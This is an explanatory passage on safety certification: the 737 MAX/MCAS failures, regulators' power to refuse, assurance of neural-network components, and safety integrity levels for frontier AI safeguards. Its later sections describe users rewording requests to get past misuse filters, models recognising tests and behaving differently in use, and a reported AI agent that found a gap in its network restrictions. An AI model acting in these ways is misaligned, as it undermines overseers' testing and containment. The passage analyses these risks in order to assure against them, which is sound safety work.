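Delegation did the most harm where it left the FAA with outdated information about the aircraft. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail's horizontal surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff, including those who decided what training pilots needed, did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

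The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it could not use that power over a danger it did not know about.

#### The grounding

The first MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with unwanted movements of the tail, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 more.

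China grounded the MAX the next day, and many other countries soon followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX a day later, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. The FAA had been waiting for evidence of danger. If it had required Boeing to show again that the aircraft was safe, the first crash would have been enough reason to ground it, because that crash cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond.

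#### The conditions for return

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Before an airline could fly a MAX again, it had to install new flight-control software that

- compares the readings of two sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree,
- activates MCAS only once each time the nose rises too far, and
- never gives MCAS more power than the pilots can overcome by pulling back on the controls.

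Airlines also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, make a check flight in each aircraft and train their pilots in a simulator. Other authorities made their own judgements rather than simply accepting the FAA's. Officials from Canada, Brazil and the European Union joined the Americans in reviewing the training, according to Good Morning America, and the European regulator kept its own ban until January 2021.

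These conditions changed what the software was required to do, which is where the original mistake lay.

#### American reforms

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which is still in force in 2026. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees' work. Before the FAA delegates a finding about a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. If this rule had applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

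The Act did not end delegation. After the grounding, the FAA itself inspected each new MAX before delivery. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume some of these inspections, alternating weeks with the agency. The inspections check only whether each aircraft matches the approved design, not whether the design is safe.

Congress has also softened one of its own deadlines. The Act barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead. There was a case for the exemption, because pilots can make mistakes when they switch between similar aircraft with different alerts. But it also shows how hard it is to enforce a deadline once a product is nearly finished.

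In 2022, staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, compared the findings about the MAX with their own process for licensing digital systems. They found no significant gaps but identified some rules and staff skills that the agency should maintain or could strengthen. This is weak reassurance, because the NRC was assessing itself.

### What lets a regulator say no

The regulator needs access to the code and design records before the customer pays. The Mk3 contract did not secure this access, so the ministry had little leverage once the helicopters had met the contract. Access is not enough if the software is too tangled to analyse, as the contractor found with the Mk2. A buyer should therefore require software that someone else can verify, and test a sample early. Boscombe Down's trials of the Mk2 cost about £1 million. The software analysis accounted for roughly a tenth of that, less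 than 0.1% of the price of the upgrade, but it took place in 1993, three years after the ministry signed the contract.

The applicant also has to bear the burden of proof. Boscombe Down and the ministry reached opposite conclusions from the same incomplete analysis of the engine software because Boscombe Down wanted evidence that it was safe, while the ministry was reassured that nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

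Refusal also requires technical staff who can recognise a gap in the evidence, and the legal power to act on it. Boscombe Down's experts could only advise, while the FAA had legal power but relied on Boeing's employees for much of its expertise. At Darlington, the Canadian regulator had legal power and hired Parnas to supply the expertise it lacked, which helps explain why it could delay a finished plant.

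Finally, the people who make licensing decisions must not be responsible for the schedule. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought the Chinook Mk2, needed it for operations and decided whether it was airworthy. Campaign4Change, a campaigning blog, quotes a draft memo that a senior RAF officer signed days after the 1994 crash. He complained that the stance of Boscombe Down, the ministry's aircraft testing centre, contrasted sharply with the front line's efforts to bring the helicopter into service. Crews needed the aircraft, so his frustration is understandable, but it shows the pressure on an adviser inside the same organisation. In 2010, after the Nimrod inquiry, Britain set up a separate regulator for military airworthiness, the Military Aviation Authority.

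### Wrongful refusal and wrongful approval

A regulator can make two mistakes: it can refuse a system that is safe enough, or approve one that is not. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, D the loss from refusing a safe system, and L the loss from approving an unsafe one. Refusal is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + L)

If approving an unsafe system and refusing a safe one would cause equal losses, the regulator should refuse only when p, the probability that the system is unsafe, exceeds 50%. If approving an unsafe system would cause 19 times the loss of refusing a safe one, the regulator should refuse whenever p exceeds 5%. But often nobody can estimate p, as Boscombe Down said of the Mk2. The regulator then has to rely more on the size of the two losses and on whether it could correct a mistake later.

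Wrongful refusal can also lead to deaths. Philip and colleagues explain that the army in Northern Ireland moved most of its troops by helicopter after a terrorist attack on a military bus in 1988. Grounding the Chinook Mk2s could have put more soldiers back on the roads. Refusing the Mk3s moved some of the risk to other Chinooks, which the ministry adapted for special forces while the Mk3s sat in storage. The Independent reports that pilots had safety concerns about this stop-gap.

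These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people whom an unavailable helicopter would have saved. A crash of an approved aircraft is public, and investigators can often trace it to a decision. This difference can make a civilian regulator too cautious. Officials in the ministry were instead under pressure to approve aircraft, because the commanders who lacked helicopters belonged to the same organisation as they did.

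A regulator can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives, but it may discover a wrongful approval only through an accident. Crashes of the MAX killed 346 people, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. A requirement, imposed before the first delivery, that MCAS compare two sensors would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

The case for refusal is strongest when a failure could kill many people and users have a reasonable alternative. Airlines could have kept flying earlier 737s while Boeing corrected MCAS, so the MAX's benefits did not justify accepting much uncertainty. The restricted release of the Mk2 is easier to defend, because the armed forces needed the aircraft and could do most of their work within the weight limit. But that need justified only a temporary exception, and the ministry took almost five years to reach a full release.

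## Certifying machine-learned components

The contractor who analysed the Chinook's engine software stopped because the programmers' code was so hard to verify. A machine-learned component is even harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. Engineers collect examples of inputs with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model gives nearly the same answers. The model is usually a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Networks can recognise things that nobody knows how to describe in code, such as a runway seen from the air. But most established methods for approving software assume that people first wrote down what the program should do and then wrote code to do it.

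### What training takes away

For example, an aircraft might use a camera in its nose to help it land. A neural network receives each picture and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners. An ordinary program then uses those positions to work out whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway.

An engineer can require the network to place the runway's corners within a certain distance of their true position, but cannot specify which patterns of light and dark make a runway. At Darlington, the engineers could write tables with one answer for every possible reading. But the number of possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness has about 2.4 million digits, and most of those pictures are meaningless noise. USCAR, a research body of American carmakers, also lists the lack of precise requirements among the difficulties of checking trained components.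 A programmer writing rules for recognising runways without machine learning would face the same problem, and engineers turn to training because they don't have those rules.

Without a full specification, they also cannot trace each requirement through the code to its tests, as assessors of conventional software expect. The network's code only does arithmetic, and it would look the same if the network had learned to recognise something other than runways. The weights make it find runways, but no single weight stands for white paint or tarmac. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a draft aviation standard, treats this loss of traceability as a central gap in current certification. Structural coverage, the DO-178C measure of how much code the tests have exercised, is also nearly useless for neural networks, because processing a single picture can run almost every line.

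Since the examples determine the behaviour, faults in the examples become faults in the network. If most of the pictures of wet runways came from one airport beside a lake, the network may have learned to detect the lake instead of the water on the runway. A network can also give a confident wrong answer when a picture's pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice, which researchers have known since 2013. An engineer could find the overflow in the earlier trip program by reading its code, but nobody can find an equivalent fault in a network by reading its millions of weights.

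Mathematical proof helps only with small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that researchers have proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, but that the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand. The collision-avoidance networks take a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state what the answer should be. For a network that takes camera images, they can usually prove only that small changes to one particular image don't change the answer.

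Statistical testing carries over best to machine-learned components, because it never depended on reading the code. A network whose weights no longer change normally gives the same answer to the same picture. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the committee behind the draft standard, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for such a network. The landing camera also has a good oracle, because surveyors know where the runway's corners are and test aircraft can record their own positions precisely. The camera's operational profile is much harder to establish.

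### What regulators ask for instead

In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap (Aviation Today, 2021). Assessors would examine whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and how the developers trained and checked the model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) now suggests questions for regulators to ask. The first concern the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which the developer has to declare.

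For the landing camera, this operational domain might be paved runways, in daylight, without snow, from five kilometres out. The developer needs data covering all of it. If ten conditions matter, such as haze, slope and the angle of the sun, and the developer divides each into five bands, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. No test programme can fly them all, so the developer has to justify which ones it leaves out. The list of conditions may also be incomplete, because it contains only those that somebody thought of.

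EASA also asks how the developer selected, labelled and protected the data. Counting pictures can overstate the amount of evidence. A two-minute approach filmed at 30 frames a second gives 3,600 pictures, but they all show one runway in one kind of weather, so they are closer to one test than to 3,600. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than one approach in 1,000 takes 2,995 approaches without a failure, however many pictures each one provides.

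Developers must then show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, by keeping some data back for testing. For the landing camera, the test data should include airports that were absent from the training data, because a network can otherwise succeed by memorising places. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds. This goes too far, because averages can mislead. A network that succeeds on 99.9% of approaches might still fail on every approach to one small airport.

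Levy and Perl want the regulator to set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a statistical test to decide whether the model stays within that probability across that range. Their test suits networks that sort pictures into classes, such as "runway" and "no runway". It makes many slightly altered copies of a picture and records the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer on each copy. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate the chance that a wrong answer's score will exceed a set threshold. A second stage repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

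Making the regulator state a number is a real improvement, because it separates the choice of an acceptable risk from the measurement. The measurement itself is weaker. To be 99% sure that the true average is no more than 0.001 above the measured one, the formula requires

ln(100) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 2.3 million pictures

A plain test without failures needs only 4,603 cases to support a failure probability of 0.001, because its formula exploits the rarity of failures. Also, when the failure probability is very small, the relevant part of the bell curve lies beyond any score the testers have observed, so the result depends on extrapolation, as it did when Butler and Finelli extended a line through six points. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 1% of exact results on the small collision-avoidance networks. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates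 would be for a network that reads camera images.

### Monitors with simple back-ups

Because nobody can show that the network is always right, designers can add a monitor, a conventional program that checks the network's answers during flight. The monitor might reject a picture that is too dark, corners that do not form a plausible runway, or a runway that jumps sideways between pictures. The aircraft then switches to a simpler back-up, such as climbing away and making another approach with radio guidance. Engineers can specify, trace and test both the monitor and the back-up in the usual way. ASTM International, a standards body, first published a practice for such arrangements in aircraft, F3269, in 2017.

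The monitor has to catch the errors the network actually makes. A taxiway beside the runway also has four corners and a plausible shape, so a monitor that checks only the shape will accept it as a runway.

Suppose the network reports a dangerously wrong runway position on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors. Together they fail once in 100,000 approaches. But the developer needs 299 real network errors, all of them caught, to show by testing, at 95% confidence, that the monitor misses no more than one in 100. Collecting these errors takes about 299,000 approaches, nearly as many as testing the whole system directly. Feeding the monitor invented errors is quicker, but they may be easier to catch than real ones. The monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can establish by analysis what it catches. They might prove, for example, that it rejects any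 reported runway position more than 50 metres from the one on a map, though this check relies on the map and the navigation signal being right.

A monitor also needs a safe alternative and time to use it. A landing aircraft can abandon its approach and climb away until quite late, but a system steering a car around a child may have less than a second to switch to a safe alternative. False alarms also add risk, because a monitor that rejects one good approach in 100 will cause many unnecessary climbs, each with a small risk.

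### Published guidance and drafts

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft draws a boundary around the network and its data processing. New rules for data and training apply inside it, and ordinary aviation standards apply outside. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than DO-178C's level C, which is for failures with "major" effects, so developers cannot use it for systems that need level A or B. The landing camera might qualify as a cross-check for pilots who are landing by other means, but not as the only guide for an automatic landing. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot, but EUROCAE now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

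Daedalean, a Swiss developer, has already applied for approval at this level for a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft and of hazards such as birds. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June that American and European regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification should follow by the end of the year. The system does not appear to have been approved yet. AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes it as adding redundancy to existing traffic-avoidance systems, which makes a missed aircraft less dangerous than if pilots relied on the camera alone.

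EASA's own rules are at an earlier stage. Its first rule proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also drafted a third issue of its guidance, which extends to systems that operate with no person present. It took comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

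ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to set safety requirements for the data as well as the model, and to give a structured argument that the result is safe. For industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how AI can fit into functional safety, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

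| Document | Field | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 (2024) | Aviation | Published, not binding |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | Aviation | Draft |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Aviation | Draft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aviation | Draft, due by 31 December |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Cars | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Any industry | Published, no requirements |
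| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Any industry | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators (2024) | Nuclear | Published principles, not binding |
| Nuclear task force's common position (2026) | Nuclear | Published, not binding |
| US guidance on planned changes (2024) | Medical devices | Final, backed by a 2022 law |

### Machine learning in reactors

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper advises developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI can do without human involvement. A model that sorts maintenance records for an engineer to check needs far less evidence than one that moves control rods. The paper sets out shared principles and leaves each regulator's requirements unchanged.

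The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software goes further, stating in its 2026 common position that its requirements "remain applicable" to machine learning. Most of those requirements concern the highest safety class, which includes reactor shutdown. The task force defines software to include all data that determine the system's calculations, so a network's weights count as software. It also considers development tools that affect the software's dependability, which would include the program that trained the network.

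The task force's position probably keeps neural networks out of reactor shutdown systems for now, although it does not ban them. A licensee would need complete requirements and a way to verify the network's weights against them. The task force accepts that alternative practices may sometimes be enough, but warns that they could be hard to justify. Little is lost by excluding networks from a simple trip on high pressure, because engineers can already specify exactly what the program should do. The loss could be larger if a network learned to recognise a developing fault that no simple limit would catch. Even then, operators could use the network as an early warning and leave the shutdown to conventional equipment.

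### Changing a model after approval

Regulators normally reassess software after a change because a small edit can have effects elsewhere in the program. Darlington's redesign made reassessment easier by confining each likely change to one module. Retraining a network, however, can alter every weight. If the developer adds 500 pictures of snow-covered runways to the training data, the network may become worse at finding concrete runways in bright sunlight, so the developer has to fly the 2,995 approaches again.

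A frozen model also cannot adapt as cameras age and airports repaint their markings, and its known weaknesses remain uncorrected. Some developers cannot freeze the model they use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a product built on another company's general-purpose model may change when the supplier updates that model without notice.

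The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. The manufacturer's application includes a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

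An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. Caption Guidance was a sensible place to start because a cardiologist still interprets the pictures and can reject poor ones. A similar plan for the landing camera might let the manufacturer retrain it for more paved runways if it repeated all the tests, but require a new application for landing at night.

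The protocol has to limit how many times a manufacturer can retake the test. Suppose a retrained model that is just bad enough to deserve rejection has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such models and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the manufacturer reuses the same test data, its developers gradually learn what the test contains. A plan should therefore count failed attempts and require a stricter test after each one.

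### Integrity levels for AI components

Ordinary integrity levels depend on how much risk a function must remove, not on how hard the component is to check. In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Diemert, Millet and colleagues propose an "AI-SIL" that combines the function's ordinary SIL with the complexity of its task. They measure complexity by how varied the inputs are and how far the right output is open to interpretation. The landing camera would then need more rigorous methods than a small network that reads three temperatures, even if both had the same SIL.

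ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by whether suitable safety methods exist. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. No known methods are adequate for class III. A separate scale describes how directly the AI affects safety. EASA also numbers its AI levels, but they describe how the system and people divide the work, so a higher level does not mean that the developers took more care.

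The case for an AI-SIL is that complexity affects how much evidence testers can collect. They could try every combination of three coarse temperature readings, but not every possible picture. However, the variety of inputs is a poor measure of how hard a task is. A sharper camera, for example, produces more varied inputs but may make runways easier to find.

An AI-SIL has the same main weakness as ordinary levels: following the prescribed methods does not establish a failure rate. Unlike conventional software, which has decades of service behind it, trained components have almost no record in safety-critical roles, so nobody knows how much a larger dataset or another robustness test reduces failures. For the most demanding combinations, a committee could define a level that no known method can reach, and suppliers might still claim to meet it.

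SAE International and EUROCAE avoid this by stopping at level C, which is the more honest course while there is so little evidence. But the limit is crude, because it treats the small temperature network the same way as the camera, even though a tester could try every input to the temperature network. The two organizations plan a second issue that covers more kinds of learning. In the meantime, a developer who wants approval above level C will have to agree on a method with the aviation authority case by case.

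## Applying integrity levels and safety cases to frontier AI

The draft aviation standard for neural networks covers components with a single job, such as finding a runway, and it stops at level C. A frontier AI model has no single job. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for hours on a user's behalf. Some researchers still want to assure such models as other industries assure dangerous software. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

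1. Frontier models can cause severe harm.
2. Nobody can test them exhaustively.
3. Other industries license dangerous software that nobody can test exhaustively, and they demand more assurance where more depends on it.
4. Therefore governments can license frontier AI in the same way.

### Testing the premises

Until recently, the first premise was a forecast. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) held that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks through cyberattacks or weapons. By August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

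How much harm a model can do depends on where people use it. Feakins and colleagues consider frontier AI safety-critical only in some settings. A model that drafts emails for one customer may run commands on a hospital's network for another, so a licensing scheme has to specify which uses it covers.

The second premise is true. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, while the trip computer with three sensors had only 69 billion possible inputs.

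The third premise is also true, but it leaves out much of what those industries do. They license software with a stated function in a known setting. Nuclear regulators also limit what an applicant may claim for the software, and usually want a simpler system as backup. The conclusion follows only if frontier AI has these features too, or if developers can supply a substitute. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that the success of safety cases elsewhere is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques behind that success carry over.

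### Capability thresholds and integrity levels

The leading developers already grade their models by capability. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but was rewriting it by August.

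Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the points at which a model could pose a serious risk without extra safeguards. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's governance bodies review a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels link growing capabilities to stricter security and limits on use. Anthropic rebuilt its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports in February 2026, so earlier comparisons describe an outdated version.

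Feakins and colleagues suggest that these levels are a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs). Both kinds of level rise with danger and bring stricter demands, but they measure different things:

| | Safety integrity level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | One safety function, such as opening a relief valve | A whole model |
| What raises the grade | The function has to remove more risk | The model can do something more dangerous |
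| Failure target | A numerical range | None |
| What the developer must do | Use methods that a standard recommends for that level | Add safeguards that the developer judges sufficient |

Crossing a capability threshold is like discovering that the pressure vessel in the earlier example can burst. The designer then knows that the plant needs a relief valve, but not how often the valve may fail. One company could respond to a High rating with a filter that misses one dangerous request in 20, another with a filter that misses one in 20,000, and both could say that they had sufficiently minimised the risk.

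*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, and the criteria come from earlier work by one of the same researchers. But anyone can check the main criticism, that the policies leave risk tolerance vague, by looking for numbers that define words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

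Stelling and colleagues want each policy to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguard. For example, if a model helps novices complete more than a stated share of the steps towards a weapon, its filter must stop a stated share of such requests. That would come close to a SIL. The numbers would still need to be justified. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that the quantitative thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's policy lacked a rigorous justification.

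A test for a dangerous capability also differs from a reliability test because one success proves that the model has the capability, while even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or gave the model the wrong tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers' policies call for evaluations designed to draw out a model's full abilities. A developer who relies on failed attempts is like Britain's defence ministry, which was reassured about the Chinook's engine software because nobody had found the danger.

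The best argument for capability thresholds is that they make companies prepare. The Carnegie Endowment calls them "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. This makes a threshold useful for deciding when safeguards are required, even though it doesn't measure how well they work.

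### A SIL for a misuse filter

A SIL could apply to a safeguard instead of the model. Suppose a company puts a filter between its model and the public. The filter's safety function is to block any answer that would help a novice make a chemical weapon. In this invented example, 200 people a year seriously seek such help, and one in 100 of those who get it would carry out an attack. Without the filter, there would be two attacks a year. If society will tolerate one attack in 100 years, the filter needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of

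0.01 / (200 × 0.01) = 0.005

That is in the SIL 2 band, the same target as for the pressure vessel's software.

But with 200 demands a year, the filter belongs on the hourly scale of IEC 61508. It would miss one person a year, or about 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, which is too many even for SIL 1.

Persistence is a bigger problem, because a person whose request is refused can reword it, whereas a relief valve that works does not cause the pipe to fail in another way. If each of the 200 people tries 200 wordings, and each wording has an independent 0.005 chance of getting through, 63% of them will succeed. To keep each person's chance at 0.005, the filter could miss only about one request in 40,000. That rate is in the SIL 4 band, beyond the claim limit for nuclear software. The company could make the target easier to meet by closing an account after a few blocked requests, provided that people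 cannot open another.

The attempts are not independent either, because once somebody publishes a wording that works, the filter fails for everyone who copies it until the company fixes it. Sharma, in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, reported in February 2026 that users could still get round many models' safeguards, though it sometimes took persistence.

The calculation also depends on how many people would seek a chemical weapon from an AI model and how many of them would succeed. Nobody has these figures, whereas reactor operators keep records of failed pumps and lost power. The number of attempts may depend on the filter, because a weak one will attract more. The filter's function is also hard to specify, since the same explanation of a chemical reaction may help both a student and a poisoner.

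Finally, the filter is often a trained model itself, so the methods that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2 don't fit it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Adding a second safeguard, such as training the main model to refuse, helps less than multiplying the two pfds suggests, because an unusual wording that makes one trained model fail may well make the other fail too.

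A SIL fits better on a conventional safeguard around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers. Engineers can state a requirement such as "No connection leaves the cluster" completely and check it on a limited set of equipment. But a figure for random failures would not be enough, because a capable model may search for a gap. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This tests the barrier well against today's models, but the next model may be better at finding gaps.

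### What three million trials show

If a system completes three million representative trials without a failure, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than one in a million. That would be excellent for a reactor shutdown system needed once a year, but at that rate an AI model used a billion times a week could still fail 1,000 times a week.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failures allowed per week at a billion uses |
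|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. A thousand failures would be a nuisance if they were wrong film dates, but intolerable if they were usable sets of instructions for a weapon.

Developers can run many copies of a model at once, an approach Butler and Finelli thought too expensive for flight computers. Three million one-hour tasks would take one copy 342 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in about four months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI, for example, had a candidate to succeed Astra less than a month after Astra's release.

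Random trials are also an inefficient way to study rare requests. If one use in a million involves a dangerous request, three million trials will include only about three. Testers can instead test dangerous requests directly. If a model handles 2,995 of them without a failure, its failure rate on such requests is at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Since these requests make up only a millionth of all uses, the overall failure rate is at most one in a billion, or one failure a week. This reaches the bottom row of the table with about 3,000 trials instead of 3 billion. But it works only if the test requests resemble real dangerous requests, and if ordinary requests never lead to the same harm.

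Each trial should also be a whole conversation or task, just as one trial of a trip program with memory is a whole sequence of readings. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context.

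### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The accidents that require a reactor's shutdown system come from worn parts, human mistakes and the weather, so they occur regardless of which readings the trip program handles worst. An attacker deliberately looks for the inputs that an AI model handles worst. Suppose that one wording in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards. Three million random tests have a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate in service depends on how many people know the wording. No sample of past use can predict that rate, because the operational profile changes as soon as the wording spreads.

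Developers respond with red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. This can find faults that random tests would miss, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If a team fails to break a filter in 1,000 hours, that is evidence of how much effort an attack takes. It may be more honest to make a claim about effort than to state a pfd. Safes are already rated this way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. An AI safeguard's rating would go out of date faster, because attackers can easily share a method and can use better models themselves.

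The model can also undermine the profile. According to Sharma, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models may perform safely in controlled tests and behave differently in use. Suppose a model misbehaves on one real task in 100 but never on a test it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. It will then misbehave on one test in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, and the testers would then claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognises every test, more testing will not reveal the misbehaviour.

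OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule is sensible because a pass is poor evidence if the model recognised the test. But developers can apply it only to recognition they can detect, such as when the model's written reasoning mentions the test. Monitoring the model in real use gives evidence about its actual operating conditions, but by then a failure can hurt someone.

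### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl justify their statistical certificate partly by the weakness of benchmarks. They cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A benchmark that uses one format could therefore pass a model that complies with harmful requests in another.

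Their method worked well on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but there is less evidence that it works on language models. In an earlier experiment, researchers randomly changed single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors. The method estimated the model's robustness at 94.44% in one case and 93.94% in another, while testing every possible change gave 94.61% and 93.84%. These estimates are impressive for a method that samples only some of the changes, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is more than the entire failure rate a regulator would allow under a limit of one in 1,000 (0.1%).

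The method's main assumption is that the scores for wrong answers follow a bell curve, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is often false for language models. When it is false, the estimates can still be accurate, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits, which leaves the excluded inputs uncertified.

Levy and Perl also describe a certificate for a car's emergency braking camera. The regulator would divide a total failure budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. This is a useful way to turn one target into several, but they present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take 73 years at a billion pictures a second.

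The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. It might show that typing errors rarely change a frontier model's answers, but it would not show that the model is safe from determined users seeking dangerous help.

### Khlaaf's case for a defined operating domain

Khlaaf, in a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, thinks the first mistake is trying to assess a general-purpose model at all. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. She wants developers to define an operational design domain, as makers of self-driving cars do, and to assess the risks of each use separately.

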